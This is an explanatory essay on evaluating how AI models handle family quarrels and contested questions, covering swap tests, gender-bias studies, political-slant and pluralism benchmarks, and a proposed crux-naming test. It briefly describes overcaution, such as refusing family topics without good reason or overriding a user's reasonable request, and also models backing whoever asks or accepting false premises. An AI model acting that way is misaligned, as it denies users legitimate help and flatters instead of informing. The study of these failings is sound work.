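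Two revisions of the Model Spec are more relevant to quarrels. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section on respecting users' ties to the people around them, which includes relationship advice as an example. The section discourages replies that could isolate someone or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. The August 2026 version clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, if Maya asks, "Why does Tom want to get rid of Mum?" and the assistant offers five possible reasons, it has accepted her premise that he wants to.

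Anthropic has a similar aim for politics. Fortune (2025) reported that the company trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes engaging with competing viewpoints in equal depth. The article linked Anthropic's announcement of this aim to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

This kind of even-handedness is appropriate for a question about taxes, or when Maya and Tom disagree only about their mother's wish, but not for a quarrel about stolen savings.

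### The swap test on 100 disputes

A swap test measures whether a model treats both parties to a dispute equally. Researchers give the model both parties' accounts, tell it that one party is the asker, and record which party it backs. They then repeat these steps with the other party as the asker.

Suppose a model goes through 100 disputes in this way and always picks somebody. In 48 it backs the asker both times, so its verdict changes sides when the asker does. In 40 it backs the same party both times. In the other 12 it backs the non-asker both times. Two figures summarise the result:

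consistency = (same party in both runs) / (all disputes)

net pull = (asker in both runs − non-asker in both runs) / (all disputes)

The model's consistency is 40%, and its net pull toward the asker is 48 − 12 = 36 points. The table compares it with three other imaginary models.

| Model | Asker both times | Same party both times | Non-asker both times | Consistency | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
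| Leans toward the asker | 48 | 40 | 12 | 40% | +36 |
| Leans both ways | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Always backs the woman (in disputes between a woman and a man) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The net pull is also the gap between verdicts for and against the asker. Of the 200 verdicts from the model that leans toward the asker, 136 (68%) favour the asker and 64 (32%) don't. Both models are less consistent than a coin flip. The model that leans both ways gives a verdict that depends on who asked in 60 of the 100 disputes. For example, it might back askers in quarrels about money and blame them in quarrels about childcare. Counting only the verdicts for and against the asker would miss this, because the model backs the asker in exactly 100 of its 200 verdicts.

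Testing for consistency also misses some bias, because a model can be perfectly consistent for a bad reason. A model that always sides with the woman would give Maya and Tom the same answer, whatever either of them had done.

A hundred disputes are enough to detect a large pull but not to rule out a small one. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points for the 36-point pull and about 15 points for the pull of zero. With 1,000 disputes, the margin for the pull of zero would shrink to about 5 points.

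Researchers should also repeat some prompts unchanged to see how often the model contradicts itself by chance. They should vary which account comes first, as Christian and Mazor did, because a preference for the first account could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for the asker. They should count refusals separately, because a model that ruled on the 30 easiest disputes and declined the other 70 might look almost perfectly consistent.

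### Changing the parties' gender

When Maya and Tom trade places in a swap test, the asker's gender changes too. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. It used 1,298 scenarios in which one person treats another badly, each turned into two messages from the person at fault. In one scenario, the writer keeps bees with a partner, has spent the money they set aside for winter sugar, and told the partner to trust the decision. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, while the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. Ten models wrote free-form replies, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the wording.

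In conflicts between partners, all ten models treated men more harshly. On average, they fully blamed the writer 23 percentage points more often when the writer was a man. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women. Women also got more sympathy and more explanation of why they might have acted as they did.

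Changing the writer's gender in these messages also changed the partner's, so the models may have been harder on men, more protective of women who had been wronged, or both. In a second set of scenarios, about public disputes such as someone taking credit for a colleague's work, Si and colleagues changed only the writer's gender. Men still got more blame, but the gap in full blame was only about 6 points. This is some evidence that the models judged the men themselves more harshly. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and was also one of the models tested. If it has the same bias, it may have rated similar wording as harsher when the reply was to a man.

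For Maya and Tom, the researchers would need to run four versions instead of two. They would vary which sibling asks and, separately, swap the names, so that a brother called Tom wants their mother to stay and a sister called Maya wants her to move. If the model always backs the sibling who wants the move, its verdict at least depends on the dispute, whereas if it always backs Maya, its verdict depends on her gender or name.

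### Looking for slant

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests for slant by changing the wording of a question rather than the person asking it. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: neutral, slightly liberal, slightly conservative, angrily liberal and angrily conservative. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, facts and coverage of different views should stay the same.

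GPT-5 Thinking scored the replies for five faults, which all have counterparts in a family quarrel:

| Fault in a political reply | What it might look like with Maya |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Putting her "worries" in scare quotes |
| Amplifying the user's slant | Taking up her word "abandon" and adding "cruel" |
| Giving political opinions as the model's own | "I'd never put my mother in a home." |
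| Covering one side more than the other | Five reasons to stay and one to move |
| Refusing without a good reason | "I can't discuss family matters." |

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the sample replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderate on angry ones, and angrily liberal questions had the largest effect.

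OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of how ChatGPT handles quarrels, because most of those replies aren't about politics. The results on angry questions are more relevant, since Maya is unlikely to ask a calm, neutral question.

Applying these rules unchanged to quarrels would be a problem because a grader that penalised every opinion the model gave as its own would mark down a reply that told Tom he was wrong to threaten his sister.

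The test uses a model to detect slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had people compare models' replies and say which political side each one favoured. Perceived slant is worth measuring because an assistant that looks biased to Tom will lose his trust even if a careful grader finds nothing wrong.

### Counting the views a reply includes

The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that range a model's reply covers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on statements others had written, and rated how well each reply from eight models represented their perspective, on a scale of 1 to 5.

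The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. A reply covers a group's view if that group gives it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is

coverage = (views covered) / (all views found)

and a model's overall score is its average over the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it. Those two views belonged to about 61% and 5% of participants, so the same reply would get about 0.66.

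The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so they typically left out more than half of the views. Even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models had covered it, the score rose only to 0.69. The models were mostly from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Including more views may make a reply look more slanted. Among the seven models that also appeared in the study of perceived slant, those that covered more views tended to look more biased (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a single bland, centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most of what people believe. The reply telling Maya and Tom that they both love their mother likewise looks neutral but leaves out most of what they believe.

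A long list isn't necessarily a good one, either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, pairs coverage with validity, which is the share of a reply's views that people hold. Suppose Maya's family has four views: their mother should stay, move, have a live-in carer, or try a home for a month. If an assistant lists three of those views and two that nobody in the family holds, its coverage is 3/4, or 75%, and its validity is 3/5, or 60%.

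The survey adds that the score depends on who chose the views that count. If Maya and Tom drew up the list, they might leave out their mother's view, which could be that her children should stop deciding for her.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief. The researchers broke people's written answers into separate claims and checked how many each model included. Maya reveals her belief in her first sentence, so an assistant that covers both sides of a general question about care homes may cover less when she asks about her own mother.

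Models can also omit a disagreement when they summarise conflicting sources. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, gave a model conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When the model was told only to summarise the sources, it often adopted one side's version, and its summary scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. The score was 0.95 when it was told to write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides, and 1.00 when it was told to preserve the conflict and say which source claimed what.

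The test covered one historical event, and another model gave the scores. The result also follows partly from the setup, because the researchers defined a neutral summary as one that accurately reports the conflict and then told the model to report the conflict. Still, the low score for a plain summary suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on the instruction "summarise both sides" when two people disagree. But even an accurate report of who said what doesn't name the crux.

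### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues, drawing partly on research about mediators, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. It therefore defines a neutral reply to a contested question by how much each side approves of it.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of a reply. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral reply, called the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Equal approval alone wouldn't be enough, because both sides could be equally unhappy with a reply.

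The researchers tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry, and collected eight replies to each. Five models each wrote one as they normally would. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. In all, 7,434 people gave their own position on four issues and rated one reply on each.

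| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These figures are average ratings, not shares of people. When people rated whether the reply deserves approval, 0.5 meant "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 meant "agree". Both sides therefore rated the balanced reply slightly below "agree" on average.

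Grok's normal reply and the balanced one have the same small gap of 0.01, but both sides preferred the balanced reply, so Grok's normal reply isn't on the frontier. When Stray and colleagues applied their definition to each issue separately, the balanced reply won on 60% of the issues.

People approved of balanced replies only slightly less than of replies that argued their own side. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a drop of less than 10% in each group. It fell further on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

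Participants found a reply that argued their own side about as fair as one that presented both sides. On average, they rated the balanced reply at most 2% lower for fairness. So when an assistant is tested on a dispute, one person's judgment that a reply was fair shows very little until the other person has read it too.

The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for crux naming. Most people will apparently tolerate a reply that makes the other side's case, but the balanced replies set out arguments without identifying the premise that divided the two sides. Participants were also reading about public policy, and Maya may find it harder to read a good case for her brother's position. Replies to angry questions got lower approval than replies to neutral ones, which is another reason to expect lower approval in a family argument.

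Approval is a poor standard when one person has done something wrong, so Tom's approval can't be the test if he is misleading people. The reply that he and Maya could both approve of might be one that didn't mention the missing money. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values. They suggest that on factual questions, people's objections to misleading arguments would push replies towards the truth, but they leave that to future research.

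### When a one-sided reply is neutral

Whether a reply is neutral also depends on the request. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis about how AI models handle political news. The experts converged on a flowchart that first sorts the user's request and then applies different rules to each type. Maya could make several of these requests on the same evening:

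| What Maya writes | Type of request | What a neutral reply does |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me explain to Tom why Mum should stay." | A request to argue one side | Argues her side |
| "Why is Tom trying to dump Mum in a home?" | A question with a loaded premise | Corrects the premise without swinging to Tom's side |
| "Should Mum move?" | A question about what ought to happen | Presents the views evenly without steering her |
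| "How common are falls at 82?" | A factual question | Gives the facts |

The rule about arguing one side usefully limits crux naming. If Maya wants help with a letter to Tom, an assistant that insists on explaining their crux instead is refusing a reasonable request. The assistant might still mention that the letter would work better if it answered what Tom actually believes.

A model also fails these standards if it treats a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. It can fail more subtly by attributing the two sides' claims differently, as the reply with "rightly points" and "feels" does.

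To see whether others could apply the standards, the researchers had two experts independently label about 160 replies as neutral or not. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether a slanted reply leaned left or right was slightly lower, at 0.65. Experts can apply a shared idea of neutrality fairly reliably, but a single expert's label shouldn't settle a close case. An AI judge adjusted to match expert labels got an F1 score of 0.86. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards.

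They also argue that companies can't credibly grade their own models, however careful their methods. Their organisation, Forum AI, keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

### A test for crux naming

An assistant could pass all of these tests and still name the wrong crux. Suppose it tells Tom and the second Maya from the numerical example, "It comes down to how likely she is to fall." The assistant would say this whoever asked, the sentence favours neither of them, and both might approve of it, but the risk of a fall isn't this Maya's crux.

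No published benchmark seems to test crux naming directly. A proposed test could combine four questions, each of which builds on existing work.

| Question | What already exists | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant name the same crux after a swap? | Swap tests of verdicts and blame | Comparing cruxes |
| Does each person accept the premise it gives them? | Mediators' restatements, and the rating of whether a reply represents someone's perspective | Putting the same reply to both people in a quarrel |
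| Would settling the crux change either person's mind? | CFAR's technique for finding cruxes, and forecasters' estimates of how far an answer would move them | Using this to score an assistant's crux |
| Does the assistant still give a verdict where one is due? | Expert standards on loaded premises and false equivalence | Mixing cases of clear wrongdoing with ordinary disputes |

For the swap, researchers would give the assistant both accounts and ask it to name the crux, first with Maya as the asker and then with Tom. A second set of runs would include only the asker's account, since that is what an assistant usually gets. In those runs, the assistant may name a different crux for each asker only because it lacks information, and it should get credit for asking a question instead of guessing.

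Someone then has to decide whether two cruxes are the same. "Whether her wish should decide despite the danger" and "whether the danger is serious enough to override her wish" are the same question in different words. "Whether Mum's wishes still count once they become inconvenient" is about the same topic, but Tom would reject it. An AI judge could make most of these comparisons, but researchers shouldn't skip checking it against human decisions first. When Goldfarb and colleagues had Claude design its own way to grade news sources, its agreement with experts about which sources were bad was barely better than chance, at 0.03. When it used the experts' standards, agreement rose to 0.79.

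To find out whether each person accepts the premise, researchers would ask them separately, "How well does this describe what you think?" They could borrow Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scale and require at least 4 out of 5 from both people. An average of 4 wouldn't be enough, because Maya could give a 5 and Tom a 3, which would mean that Tom doesn't recognise his own view. As in mediation, a person may accept a premise that is unfair to the other, so Maya and Tom should each read the whole reply.

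The hardest question is whether settling the crux would change anyone's mind. Before Maya and Tom see the assistant's reply, researchers would ask each of them privately what they would decide if the premise were true and if it were false. Suppose that, in 70 disputes, both people's decisions depend on the assistant's crux in 21, one person's in 28 and nobody's in 21. The assistant has found a double crux in 30% of the disputes and a crux for at least one person in 70%. Researchers should report both rates, because a crux for one person is still useful if the assistant says whose it is.

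Some disputes have no single crux, so the test must not penalize an assistant for saying so. Researchers could check that answer by asking the same private questions about every premise either person raised. If no premise would change a decision, the assistant was probably right.

If the crux is factual, researchers could check people's predictions about themselves by paying for the occupational therapist's visit and seeing how Maya and Tom respond to the answer. A visit can't settle a value crux, but researchers could test it on another case, such as the mother's driving.

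The last part guards against an assistant that treats every quarrel as a difference of opinion. Researchers would add disputes in which someone has lied, stolen, made a threat or misread a leaflet. A panel would decide in advance which disputes call for a verdict, without knowing who the asker was. Suppose 30 of 100 disputes do, and the assistant gives the right verdict in 24 of them (80%) but also rules on 7 of the 70 that involve reasonable disagreement (10%). Researchers need both figures because an assistant could get a perfect 100% on the first by always taking a side, or a perfect 0% on the second by never giving a verdict.

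Testers should also swap who is asking in these disputes. If an assistant tells Maya it is wrong for Tom to take their mother's money, it should tell Tom the same when he asks whether his sister is overreacting about the withdrawals.

Researchers shouldn't combine the four results into a single score, because an average could hide poor ones. An assistant that answered every quarrel with "you have different values" would be perfectly consistent after a swap, and many people would accept the description. It would do badly only when researchers asked whether anyone would change their mind, or gave it a case of theft.

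Researchers could run the swaps and the wrongdoing cases on thousands of written disputes without recruiting anyone. The other two parts are slow and expensive because they need both people from a real quarrel. A cheaper first step would be to simulate the people, as Liu et al. did with their invented colleagues, and fix their beliefs in advance. Researchers could give Tom and each of the three Mayas their numbers, let the assistant question them, and see whether it names the risk for the first Maya, both premises for the second and the wish for the third. An assistant that failed this test would be unlikely to do better with a real brother and sister, whose beliefs can change.
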